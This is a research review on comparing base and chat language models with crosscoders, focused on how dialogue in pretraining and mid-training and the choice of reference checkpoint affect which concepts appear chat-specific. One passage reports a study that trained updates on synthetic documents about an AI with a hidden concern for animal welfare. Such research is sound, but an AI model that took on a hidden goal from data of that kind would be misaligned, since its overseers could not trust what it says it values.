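That explanation fits the worked example, but it was offered after the result was known. Qwen2.5 comes from a different developer and differs from the other models in much more than its conversation data. Lighter post-training would also leave a small gap. So would a few very large activation entries, because they would dominate the variance, and a dictionary that reconstructed them accurately would score well whatever else it missed. A controlled test would train the same base model twice, with and without the conversations, give both versions the same post-training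 and repeat the measurement.

The explanation also doesn't fit one part of the result well. The dictionaries were trained only on SlimPajama, which is general text, so they would have had little chance to learn concepts specific to conversation. A base model trained on many conversations should have more of these concepts, so Qwen2.5 should lose more on chat logs, but it loses less. Perhaps training on conversations made the model process both kinds of text in similar ways, but the experiment doesn't test this.

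Dictionaries also transfer well in models other than Qwen. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that dictionaries trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B worked on its chat version with no significant loss, except at the last layer. When the researchers replaced the activations at a middle layer with a dictionary's reconstruction, prediction loss rose by 0.162 in the base version and by only 0.090 in the chat version. Galichin and colleagues tested the same pair of models and did not single it out as an exception. How well a dictionary transfers evidently depends on the measure, and a good score alone is weak evidence that the base model was trained on dialogue.

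### Changing the reference checkpoint

A more direct experiment would hold the chat model fixed, train one crosscoder against a checkpoint from before mid-training and another against the released base, and see which latents are chat-specific in the first comparison but not in the second. There appears to be no published study of this kind, although the tools exist. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to pairs and triplets of pretraining checkpoints. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) pairs one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a series of fine-tuned checkpoints, so it varies the fine-tuned model rather than the base.

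*ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) varied the reference model, but it compared outputs rather than concepts. It measured how close the token probabilities of a model that had finished reinforcement learning were to those of its base before and after mid-training. The final model was much closer to the mid-trained checkpoint, though the paper shows this only in a plot and gives no figure for the gap. Some closeness is expected, since the final model was built from the mid-trained one. The tokens whose probability increased most from the earlier checkpoint to the final model included "Therefore", "So" and "boxed". These belong to worked reasoning more than to conversation, so dialogue may have had little to do with the shift.

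*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) mid-trained seven base models on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science and chat, with the chat turns marked "User:" and "Assistant:", and then applied reinforcement learning. It compared checkpoints using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two networks arrange the same set of inputs, with 1 for a perfect match. In the three models tested this way, the CKA between the mid-trained checkpoint and the final model was above 0.998. In Granite 3.3 8B, mid-training changed the weights about 580 times as much as reinforcement learning did, so almost all of the difference in weights between the original base and the final model would come from mid-training.

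Reinforcement learning changed the weights by 0.04% of their size when applied straight to the original Granite base, and by 0.03% when applied after mid-training. Because the change was tiny in both cases, this control counts against the idea that mid-training had already made most of the changes reinforcement learning would otherwise make. The experiment also left out supervised fine-tuning, although other measurements show larger changes at that stage. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the accuracy of a simple classifier that reads information from OLMo 2 7B's activations rose from 0.787 to 0.953 during supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. CKA is also a coarse measure, because it compares whole representations and could miss a few dozen new latents.

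The best-controlled evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who pretrained small models on web text, gave some of them a mid-training phase and then fine-tuned them all in the same way. Models with code in their mid-training mix changed less when fine-tuned on code, mainly in the last layer. But the fine-tuned models were very similar with or without mid-training. This matches the worked example, in which the chat model stays the same and fine-tuning changes a better-prepared base model less.

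They found almost no benefit from instruction data, however. They fine-tuned their largest model, with a billion weights, on LIMA, a small set of instructions and responses. Its loss was 3.316 whether or not the mid-training mix had contained 5% instruction data, and 3.315 with a mix focused on general knowledge and dialogue. Code, by comparison, had lowered the loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888. A modest amount of dialogue may therefore have little effect on a small model. But loss is an indirect measure of concepts, and the researchers compared internal representations only for code.

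Some concepts are already present in checkpoints from before mid-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent traits such as sycophancy and malice in successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding them to the finished chat model's activations still pushed its replies towards the trait, although the earliest directions were only loosely aligned with the later ones. Humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A latent for sycophancy would probably count as shared between the chat model and nearly any earlier checkpoint, whether or not that checkpoint had seen dialogue in mid-training.

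### When post-training replaces a dialogue concept

In the worked example, the concept only grows. Post-training may instead replace what a base model learned about conversations. In that case, training the base model on dialogue adds to the differences that a crosscoder finds.

Suppose mid-training gives the base model a concept for the start of an assistant's reply, and post-training replaces it with a different one that does a similar job. Comparing the chat model with the released base shows the old concept as base-only and the new one as chat-only. Comparing it with a checkpoint from before mid-training, which had neither concept, shows only the new one, again as chat-only. Both comparisons find the same number of chat-only latents, so someone who counts only those would miss the effect of the mid-training data.

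In Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues found base-specific latents for assistant dialogue that could fit this pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, one base-specific latent seems to be active when an assistant starts to respond to an instruction. A chat-specific latent in the same crosscoder is active at the end of an instruction, often just before the response. The chat-specific latent could be a successor to the base-specific one, but no experiment has tested that.

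Fine-tuning can apparently replace many of a model's concepts. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, supervised fine-tuning quickly gave Qwen3-4B-Base many new features and removed many of its old ones, while reinforcement learning added relatively few. The fine-tuning data was another model's reasoning, so ordinary chat training may have different effects.

In Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK crosscoder found only a few base-only latents, which suggests that wholesale replacement is rarer, at least in the middle layer. The dialogue latents in Claude and Gemma came from L1 crosscoders, so latent decoupling could have produced them even if post-training replaced nothing. Minder and colleagues checked the chat-only latents for this error but mostly did not examine the base-only ones.

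A dialogue latent could appear base-only because its concept is always active in the chat model. Suppose the chat model represents "this is a conversation with an assistant" at the same strength on every token. The crosscoder can then capture the concept in the constant offset b_chat, which carries no sparsity penalty, and the latent's chat direction shrinks to zero. Researchers could check for this by projecting the chat model's activations onto the latent's base direction. The values should be high on every kind of text if the concept is always active, and low even in conversations if post-training discarded it.

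## Finding out what the base model has seen and where a shared concept came from

A concept that appears in both the base and the chat model didn't necessarily come from dialogue data. It could also come from ordinary web text, in which people and chatbots answer questions and turn down requests. Before attributing a shared concept to mid-training, a researcher needs to know whether the base model saw dialogue at that stage and whether it had learned the concept before mid-training began.

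### What developers disclose

Olmo 3 has the most complete public record of its training data. Ettinger and colleagues list every source in its 100-billion-token mid-training mix, with token counts. One source is the supervised fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, an earlier family of chat models. Such data is normally used only in post-training. Another source is Flan, a collection of benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions with answers. The mix also contains worked reasoning and several sets of machine-written questions and answers.

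How much of this counts as dialogue depends on the definition. The table starts with the strictest definition, and each later row adds one kind of text to the row above.

| What counts as dialogue | Tokens | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 fine-tuning data | 1.1 billion | 1% |
| Adding Flan | 6.1 billion | 6% |
| Adding worked reasoning | 14.4 billion | 14% |
| Adding machine-written questions and answers | 28.3 billion | 28% |

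The exposure continues in the long-document stage after mid-training. About two thirds of the text in that stage (33 billion tokens for the smaller model and about 66 billion for the larger) comes from the mid-training mix. If the developers sampled the mix evenly, this adds roughly 2 billion tokens of Tülu 3 and Flan for the smaller model and 4 billion for the larger before the base checkpoint.

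Ettinger and colleagues did remove the chat template from this data and put blank lines between messages instead. They did so because, in a trial run, a model that had seen the template's special tokens during mid-training kept producing them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, largely because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02, still below 49.43.

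For Olmo 3, Chan and colleagues seem to be right that template markers don't appear in pretraining data, though the base model has seen instructions and responses. Latents tied to the template's tokens should look new in the chat model, but a concept such as "this is a request" could have formed in mid-training, where only blank lines separated the turns.

Ettinger and colleagues also trained two models that are close to the matched pair needed for a controlled test of dialogue. They ran mid-training twice on 100 billion tokens, once with the instruction data and worked reasoning and once without. Including this data raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. They compared only benchmark scores. A crosscoder trained on the two checkpoints could show which concepts the extra data added, but it couldn't separate the effect of the instructions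 from that of the reasoning.

Other developers disclose much less. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states that pretraining included "high-quality multi-task instruction data", as it had for earlier Qwen models, to improve instruction following, but it doesn't give an amount. Most Qwen2 models were trained on about 7 trillion tokens, so even a 0.1% share would be 7 billion tokens, more than all the Tülu 3 and Flan data in Olmo 3's mid-training mix.

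The pretraining data grew to 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), it includes text written by a chat model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, mainly on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Such text could pass on an assistant's style even when it isn't laid out as dialogue. The report's description of the pretraining data gives no figure for dialogue and doesn't mention instruction data. Galichin and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's small transfer loss to its base models having seen a lot of conversation. This is plausible given what is known of Qwen2, but the report's description doesn't confirm it.

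*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training mix for Llama 3.1 as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. These categories describe subject matter, so dialogue could fall under any of them. The text runs to the end of 2023, so it covers ChatGPT's first year. Meta also deleted lines that appeared more than six times in any batch of 30 million documents. This probably removed many stock chatbot phrases, but only where they were on their own line.

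The most important gap in the documentation of training data is for Gemma 2, because so many base-versus-chat comparisons use it. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports training on 2 trillion tokens for the 2B model, 8 trillion for the 9B and 13 trillion for the 27B, and lists web documents, code and science articles among the sources. Its pretraining section doesn't mention dialogue, but it covers only what changed since the first Gemma. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google gave more weight to "relevant, high-quality data" towards the end of the earlier model's training, which may or may not have included dialogue.

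The two smaller Gemma 2 models raise a further difficulty because Google trained them by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the predictions of a larger teacher. Ordinary training on a text minimises −log P(x), where x is the token that actually comes next. Distillation instead minimises

−Σ P_teacher(x) log P_student(x)

summed over every token x that could come next. Suppose a web page contains the question "Can you explain this?" followed by the reply "No". Ordinary training pushes the model towards "No". A teacher that has seen many helpful assistants might give "Sure" a probability of 40%, and distillation then pushes the student towards 40% as well, although the word isn't on the page. The student can thus pick up habits from dialogue that it never saw. Google doesn't name the teacher, though a remark about model sizes suggests that the 27B model taught the 9B one.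 Even a complete list of the 2B model's training documents wouldn't rule out indirect exposure to dialogue.

Few developers make it easy to find out what their base models were trained on. ByteDance is an exception. Its Seed-OSS has one base version trained with synthetic instruction data and another trained without it.

### Quick tests for undisclosed dialogue

A simple test is to give the base model only the start-of-document marker and let it write. Since the model has learned to predict its training documents, its output should resemble them. When Llama 3 8B picks the most likely token at every step, it writes a multiple-choice arithmetic question, gives the answer and stops. Exercises like this are rare on ordinary web pages, so the result suggests that Meta included exam-style data, though it isn't evidence of conversations with an assistant. Phi-3, whose developers used a lot of synthetic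 text, produces a coding question followed by a chatbot-style reply.

The test often misses training data that a model is known to have seen. JetMoE's developers describe a late training phase on selected data, yet the model's output begins with ordinary C code. A version of Mistral fine-tuned on a large set of instructions writes an article about building a birdhouse. The base version of Mistral lists things to do in Tulsa. This could mean that it saw little instruction data, or only that its output is more likely to begin with a travel article.

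One document per model is a very small sample. In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, the Tülu 3 data makes up 1.1% of the tokens but only about 0.6% of the documents. If the model's random samples matched that mix, a researcher would need about 490 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one Tülu 3 document. Flan makes up about 6% of the documents, so 47 samples would be enough. Real samples would also reflect the much longer pretraining phase, which would raise both numbers. Finding no dialogue in a few dozen samples is therefore weak evidence that the model never saw any.

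Another option is to ask the base model questions using its chat version's template. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B handles the template without trouble, which fits Yang and colleagues' statement about instruction data in earlier Qwen models. The base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeats the question or writes nonsense, but it does better when the template labels the reply "assistant" instead of "model". This is evidence against the model having seen much dialogue in Google's template, though it could still have seen dialogue in another layout.

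Ettinger and colleagues' trial with special tokens suggests a more specific check. If a base model produces the template's special tokens without being prompted to, they were almost certainly in its training data. If it doesn't, it may still have been trained on dialogue, since Olmo 3 learned from dialogue that had no such tokens. Prompting with labels such as "User" and "Assistant" is a poor test because a capable model can use them to work out what kind of text to continue, even if it was only trained on interviews and plays. A question without labels is a stricter test. A model that answers it and stops is behaving more like an assistant than one that adds more questions, as if continuing a worksheet.

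Asking a model who trained it tests specifically for chatbot text in its training data. The early Gemma 2 2B hybrids in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* answered "OpenAI". With half of the layers replaced, the model had begun to follow instructions but was still as direct as the base version. It named Gemma and Google only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25, out of 26.

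The researchers' view that this answer came from the base layers fits what Google discloses about post-training. Google filtered examples of mistaken identity out of its synthetic post-training data and used only the prompts from a large public collection of chatbot conversations. The base layers could have learned the association from web pages or from the teacher. Google would have had little reason to add conversations with a competitor's assistant, so web pages that quote or discuss ChatGPT seem the likelier origin. However, this evidence is one answer from a hybrid network that nobody trained as a whole.

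### Refusal in base models

Base models often refuse harmful requests, even though a model that only continues documents has no obvious reason to. Refusal is therefore a less reliable marker of assistant training than it seems. Given 100 harmful requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. These figures count only answers that open with a typical refusal phrase, so they may miss some refusals. A small change to the prompt can also alter a base model's refusal rate considerably.

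In Qwen and Gemma, the base and chat versions seem to represent refusal the same way. Adding the chat version's refusal direction to the base version's activations raised the base version's refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. Chat training apparently strengthened something the base model already had, so the concept should appear at least partly shared in a crosscoder.

We can't tell where the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 9B got the shared concept. Yang and colleagues' statement implies that Qwen 1.5's pretraining mix included instruction data, and Gemma 2 9B learned from a teacher model with its own training history. Both models also came out after ChatGPT, so the web text they were trained on may contain ChatGPT's refusals.

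Most of these sources can't explain why the base version of LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests. All of its web text dates from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its other training data, such as code and books, is unlikely to contain refusals by an AI assistant. Pythia 12B, which also learned from older text, refused 13% of them. A base model can therefore learn to refuse from ordinary human writing. The prompts may have helped, since they labelled the reply as an assistant's, and human assistants also decline improper requests.

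This doesn't establish that newer base models learned to refuse in the same way. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. When researchers strengthened LLaMA 1's own refusal direction, it often responded that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. The refusal directions of LLaMA 1 and Vicuna also matched less closely than those of the base and chat versions of Qwen or Gemma. We would expect these differences if chatbot text had taught the newer base models an assistant's way of refusing. But LLaMA 1 is a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, and its weakness could also explain the differences.

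*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives a contrasting example, comparing successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. The base model rarely refused, and Labunets found no direction in its activations that controlled refusal. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the 60 test requests and had such a direction, which later post-training largely preserved. Labunets notes that the comparison does not isolate the cause of the change, because the checkpoints differ in data, objective and training history.

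OLMo 2 1B's small size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 1.5 0.5B is half as large and its base version does refuse. A lack of instruction data can't be the whole explanation either, at least if OLMo 2 1B followed the same recipe as the larger OLMo 2 models. Their mid-training mix included instructions from Flan, and Ettinger and colleagues took their own Flan data from that mix. But Flan consists of benchmark tasks, which give a model little to refuse. To predict which of an assistant's concepts a base model will have, a researcher therefore needs to know what the instructions asked for and how the responses handled them, as well as whether the model saw instruction data.

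### Character traits and the assistant direction

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found their early trait directions in Olmo 3 7B by prompting 17 of its checkpoints with text about a fictional person called Alex. One prompt might describe Alex as malicious and another as harmless, and the model would continue each with what Alex did in some situation. They kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. To get a direction for malice, they subtracted the average activation of the harmless continuations from that of the malicious ones.

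That direction had reached roughly its full effectiveness after about 12 billion tokens. Mid-training began more than 5 trillion tokens later, so it can't have introduced the concept. The concept may have appeared even earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text.

The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, where 1 means identical and random directions in a space this large would score close to 0. The similarity rose steadily during training, and the largest changes came early. The directions already existed before mid-training, which may have refined them further.

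The earliest public checkpoint of a second model, Apertus 8B, already had usable directions for the traits at 1.4% of pretraining. But directions for malice taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model. A base model can apparently represent a trait early on and represent it differently later. A researcher who finds a concept in an early checkpoint should therefore also test whether the early direction still works in the chat model.

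The four traits in this study (malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) are common in human writing and have no special link to assistants. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the assistant itself. They had chat models answer the same 240 questions as themselves and in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They then subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the model's normal answers to get the assistant direction.

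They then added this direction to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had the models complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and spiritual or religious purposes less often. After "I would describe myself as", words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful" became more common. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant direction mainly builds on helpful human characters from pretraining, and that associations such as being an AI come later, in post-training.

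The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. First-person job descriptions nearly always come from humans, so the openings encourage human answers, and the test might miss a link between the direction and AI in the base model. An opening such as "I am a computer program that" would give that link more chance to appear. The researchers also took the direction from chat models, so the experiment shows what the direction represents in a base model, not whether the base model uses it when processing a dialogue.

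Either base model may have been trained on dialogue data, although Google trained Gemma 2 27B without a teacher, which removes one possible source. Even so, the result suggests that researchers shouldn't assume a shared latent for helpfulness came from chatbot dialogues. A good consultant does much of what an assistant does, and consultants have been writing on the web for decades.

### When to attribute a concept to mid-training

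The evidence supports attributing a shared concept to mid-training only if the concept is weak in the checkpoint just before that phase and strong in the one just after. A high value in the released base model isn't enough, because web text could have produced it. The table applies this rule to the examples above.

| Just before mid-training | Just after | Likely source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
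| strong | strong | earlier pretraining | malice in Olmo 3 7B |
| weak | strong | mid-training | none of those above |
| weak or unknown | weak | post-training | refusal in OLMo 2 1B |
| unknown | strong | undetermined | refusal in Gemma 2 9B |

The second row has no example because nobody has made the necessary measurements for an assistant's concepts, not because the evidence is against it. Of the four model families above whose developers describe their training data, only Olmo 3 comes with the full set of checkpoints. In Olmo 3, traits such as malice fall in the first row, but it is not yet known which row refusal and the sense of being an AI assistant belong in.

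The rule needs care when a concept has been growing throughout pretraining. Suppose its strength is 0.40 at one checkpoint, 0.45 at the checkpoint 100 billion tokens later, where mid-training begins, and 0.50 after another 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The concept was already rising at that rate before mid-training, so the last increase may only continue the earlier trend. If it had jumped from 0.45 to 0.90, the earlier trend would explain only a small part of the increase. Telling these cases apart requires at least two checkpoints from before mid-training.

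Even a sharp jump may not come from the dialogue, because other things also change during mid-training. For example, developers often lower the learning rate then, which can change a model by itself. Ettinger and colleagues faced a similar problem when testing individual datasets, so they trained one copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of the new data mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and another on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Researchers could do the same with dialogue and measure the concept in both copies. If it grows equally in both, the dialogue didn't cause the increase.

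## Choosing the reference checkpoint

The released base is the right reference for measuring what post-training added, provided that post-training started from it. To measure the effect of all assistant training, researchers need a reference that wasn't trained on dialogue data. It could be an earlier checkpoint of the same model, a second base that the developer trained without instruction data, a model older than ChatGPT, or a control that the researchers train themselves. Each of these also differs from the chat model in ways unrelated to dialogue, and a crosscoder will pick up those differences too.

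### The checkpoint that post-training started from

The released base can be mislabelled, even though its obvious name makes it look like the easy choice. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found several mislabelled checkpoints in OLMo 2, the model family before Olmo 3. They planned to copy activations between the base and chat versions of the 1-billion-weight model, so they first checked that the chat version had come from the base. For each weight matrix, they calculated the cosine similarity between a candidate base and the chat model, OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, and then took the median over all matrices.

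| Candidate base for OLMo 2 1B | Similarity to the chat model |
|---|---|
| 3 billion tokens into mid-training | 0.973 |
| 24 billion tokens into mid-training | 0.990 |
| End of mid-training, 51 billion tokens | 0.995 |
| Default download, labelled "main" | 0.000 |

A chat model's weights normally stay close to those of its base. The same measure gives 0.9999 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.987 for Llama 3.2 1B. We would expect a value near zero for two networks that started from different random weights, since these can behave alike even though their internal units are arranged differently. Yahia and colleagues don't establish where the default file came from. They instead used the checkpoint at the end of mid-training, stage2-ingredient3-step23852-tokens51B.

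Researchers could still train a crosscoder on the default base and the chat model, since the method can compare even models with different architectures. But the result would mix the effects of post-training with any differences between two separate training runs. Checking whether a shared latent has the same direction in both models would also be pointless, because there would be no reason to expect the directions to match.

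The 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 has a different labelling error. Its default base is identical to a checkpoint labelled as 1,871 billion tokens into pretraining and to another labelled as 34 billion tokens into mid-training. At most one of the three labels can be right. If the file is the finished base, someone who compared the checkpoint labelled as pretraining with the released base would find no difference, and might conclude that mid-training had changed nothing. Three early checkpoints of this model also perform like an untrained network, although the ones around them work normally.

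Researchers can catch most of these errors before training a crosscoder. They can find duplicates by comparing file hashes and detect a broken checkpoint with a short benchmark run. They can also measure each checkpoint's similarity to the chat model, which should rise during training and peak at the checkpoint where post-training began. A high similarity alone proves little, because the checkpoint less than halfway through mid-training already scores 0.990.

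### Averaged checkpoints

OLMo 2 1B has a single path from pretraining through mid-training to the chat model. The larger models don't, because their developers ran mid-training several times and averaged the resulting weights. The runs for OLMo 2 7B and 13B used the data in different orders. For Olmo 3 32B, Ettinger and colleagues averaged two runs with different random seeds. The average beat the two runs on maths by 2.9 and 1.6 points.

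With two runs, the mid-trained checkpoint is

θ = ½(θ₁ + θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights at the end of each run. Neither run passes through θ, so the averaged model has no predecessor within mid-training. Its last single ancestor is the checkpoint from which both runs started. Measuring a concept in the two runs and averaging the results doesn't solve the problem, because activations don't change in proportion to the weights. A concept with strength 0.5 in one run and 0.9 in the other need not have strength 0.7 in the averaged model.

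Yahia and colleagues dealt with this by treating one run as representative, the third for the 7-billion-weight model and the fourth for the 13-billion-weight model. Researchers could also average the runs' weights at matching steps and measure the concept in each average. The 1-billion-weight model doesn't have this problem, so it is convenient for measuring a concept just before and just after mid-training.

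### Going back to before mid-training

For OLMo 2 1B, the last checkpoint before mid-training is stage1-step1907359-tokens4001B. For Olmo 3, it is the final checkpoint of the first training stage (on the Dolma 3 Mix dataset), not the released Olmo-3-1025-7B or Olmo-3-1125-32B.

Using the earlier checkpoint removes the dialogue in mid-training from the reference, along with everything else the model learned in that phase. The similarities in the table above give a rough idea of how much that is. If two sets of weights have the same length and a cosine similarity of c, the distance between them is √(2(1 − c)) times that length. For OLMo 2 1B, the distance to the chat model is about 10% of that length from the end of mid-training and 23% from the checkpoint 3 billion tokens into mid-training. Using the earlier checkpoint therefore more than doubles the distance between the reference and the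 chat model, and most of the extra distance may have nothing to do with dialogue.

The difference is most visible in maths and code. When Ettinger and colleagues replaced the maths, code and worked reasoning in a mid-training mix with more web text, questions and instructions, the model scored 27.5 on maths, compared with 57.3 for the final mix. A reference from before mid-training would probably be similarly weak, so latents for algebra or programming could appear on the chat-only list next to latents for refusal. Researchers can recognise an algebra latent by reading the passages that activate it. The origin of a latent for "explaining the next step" is harder to identify, because the model could have learned it from worked solutions or from an assistant's replies.

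Olmo 3's long-document stage also extends the context length from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Researchers can avoid the most obvious effects of this change by comparing the models only on text that fits in the shorter window.

The learning rate is harder to control for. At a high rate, each update is large, so the weights keep moving around a good solution without settling into it. Developers lower the rate near the end of training so that the weights can settle. A checkpoint from before the decrease has had less training, and its weights also haven't settled.

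Activation size may change too, which affects every latent's score. Suppose the chat model's activations are 1.5 times as long as the early checkpoint's. A concept that makes up the same share of both then has a relative norm difference of 1 − 1/(2 × 1.5), or 0.67, which is outside the shared band. Dividing each model's activations by their average length before training the crosscoder corrects this.

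Some evidence also suggests that a base model remains distinct from a chat model after seeing instruction data. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained small weight updates on several checkpoints of the larger Olmo 3 model, using synthetic documents about an AI with a hidden concern for animal welfare. They then added each update to the final chat model and measured how decisive its preferences were. The unaltered chat model scored 61.3. Updates trained on checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to between 31.9 and 44.2, while the score was 63.4 with an update trained on the mid-trained checkpoint.

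By this measure, the important change came with supervised fine-tuning, even though the mid-trained checkpoint had already seen instructions and responses. The researchers didn't train an update on a checkpoint from before mid-training, so we don't know whether using an earlier checkpoint would make a difference.

### Trinity Large TrueBase

Arcee AI publishes an early checkpoint, TrueBase, specifically for this kind of research. Arcee saved it 10 trillion tokens into a run of 17 trillion, before lowering the learning rate. *Trinity Large*, the post that announced the model, says that most base releases contain some instruction data but TrueBase doesn't. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the checkpoint's description page, also lists its instruction data as "None".

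*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) largely supports this description. It divides pretraining into three phases and mentions instruction datasets such as Flan only when describing the later stage that extended the context length. The first phase lasted 10 trillion tokens according to the announcement and about 11 trillion according to the report's proportions. Either way, TrueBase comes from no later than the end of that phase.

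Still, TrueBase was probably trained on many questions and answers. Arcee's data supplier rewrote web pages in various ways, including as question-and-answer pairs. The rewritten pages make up about 6.5 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens prepared for the model, and the report describes all three phases as using the same mixture with different amounts of maths and code. The report doesn't give the number of question-and-answer pairs. "No instruction data" therefore seems accurate for instruction datasets, but the training text could still include questions followed by direct answers.

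Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* states that the company made its chat model from the finished base. The differences between that chat model and TrueBase would therefore include the effects of the last 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the lower learning rate and the longer context. From TrueBase to the finished base, the score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rises from 48.2 to 65.2, while the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rises only from 88.1 to 90.1.

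TrueBase is also impractical for many research groups because it has 398 billion weights. Arcee AI publishes a similar checkpoint of a 26-billion-weight model, described in *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*. However, that checkpoint was taken 8.8 trillion tokens into a 10-trillion-token run, after two of the three training phases, when the model had already been trained on a lot of maths and code.

### A twin trained without instruction data

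Seed-OSS allows a more direct comparison because its two base versions, each with 36 billion weights, are meant to differ only in their instruction data. Seed-OSS-36B-Base was trained with synthetic instruction data, and Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn without it. ByteDance released both in August 2025 because such data "may affect the post-training research" (ByteDance Seed, *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release*, 2025).

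The version with instruction data does better on nine of the eleven benchmarks in ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models* (2025), but usually not by much. The table shows eight of the eleven benchmarks, and the difference on the other three is between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

| Benchmark | With instruction data | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 81.7 | 61.3 | +20.4 |
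| MBPP (code) | 80.6 | 74.6 | +6.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 65.1 | 60.4 | +4.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 76.8 | 75.6 | +1.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.9 | 84.8 | +0.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5.8 | 7.4 | −1.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 31.7 | 35.2 | −3.5 |

The gap on MATH suggests that much of the instruction data was hard maths problems with worked solutions, though the model may also have learned from the data to present answers in the form the test requires. In either case, a crosscoder trained on the twins would find differences in mathematics as well as in dialogue.

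ByteDance made its chat model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, from the version with instruction data. The version without that data is therefore a sibling of the chat model's base, not an ancestor of the chat model. ByteDance doesn't state what text replaced the instruction data, or whether the two versions split from a common checkpoint or started separately. The similarity test that Yahia and colleagues used could help determine whether they split. A value near 0 would point to separate runs from different starting weights, while a value near 1 would suggest a late split.

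Even so, researchers could use these three models to run a version of the missing experiment, keeping the chat model fixed and changing the reference. If a latent is chat-specific when the chat model is compared with the twin, but not when it is compared with its actual base, the latent likely comes from instruction data in pretraining. Researchers could check this by looking for the same concept in a direct comparison of the two bases.

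Some users doubt that the version without instruction data is as clean as its name suggests. In *What was the underlying training data distribution?*, a discussion thread opened by treehugg3, one commenter called the model "substantially contaminated with synthetic data", reporting that it mostly produced maths and physics questions with answers and that its stories read like early ChatGPT.

The examples in the thread are weaker evidence than they seem. The prompt was the single letter "A", which often labels the first option in a multiple-choice question, and several of the outputs continue it that way. Another, on whether 6,532,114 is a perfect square, reads like a page from a maths-help website. The commenter later withdrew part of the reasoning after other prompts produced other kinds of text, but still saw many questions and instructions that seemed to come from a language model. A later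 comment describes a quick blind test in which neither twin's prose seemed more machine-written than the other's.

This doesn't contradict ByteDance, which claims only to have left out synthetic instruction data. The model could have picked up both the questions and the style from web pages. The twin is a suitable reference for measuring the effect of ByteDance's instruction data, but not the effect of all dialogue.

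There are also smaller matched pairs in DataDecide, a set of billion-weight models that differ in their pretraining data. One pair uses the same web-based collection with and without Flan. Yahia and colleagues tested the DataDecide models on two measures of social stereotypes and found that leaving out Flan barely changed the overall score, from 56.2 to 55.3 on one and from 61.0 to 61.4 on the other. Stereotypes are common in ordinary text, so this finding shows little about an assistant's concepts, but the same pair could be used to study those concepts.

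### A model from before ChatGPT

The only way to rule out ChatGPT's writing, both from the web and from instruction datasets, is to choose a model whose training text predates ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 and Pythia both meet this condition. But comparing either with a current chat model would reveal little about dialogue, because the models also differ in size, design, training text and ability, and nearly everything models have gained in several years could look specific to the chat model.

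Older models are more useful for testing whether a model can learn a concept without any chatbot text in its training data, as with refusal in LLaMA 1. If an older model lacks the concept, though, it may have been too weak to learn it.

Researchers can also compare an older base model with a chat model made from it. Vicuna, for example, was made from LLaMA 1 7B. Pythia has no official chat version, but its final checkpoint, step143000, is small enough for a research group to post-train. Such a comparison gives a clean baseline, though the result may not carry over to larger and more recent models.

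### Training a control

The strongest design uses two mid-training runs that start from the same checkpoint and differ only in dialogue. The control run replaces each dialogue with non-dialogue text of the same length in tokens, and keeps the learning rate and the order of the remaining documents the same. Both models then go through identical post-training.

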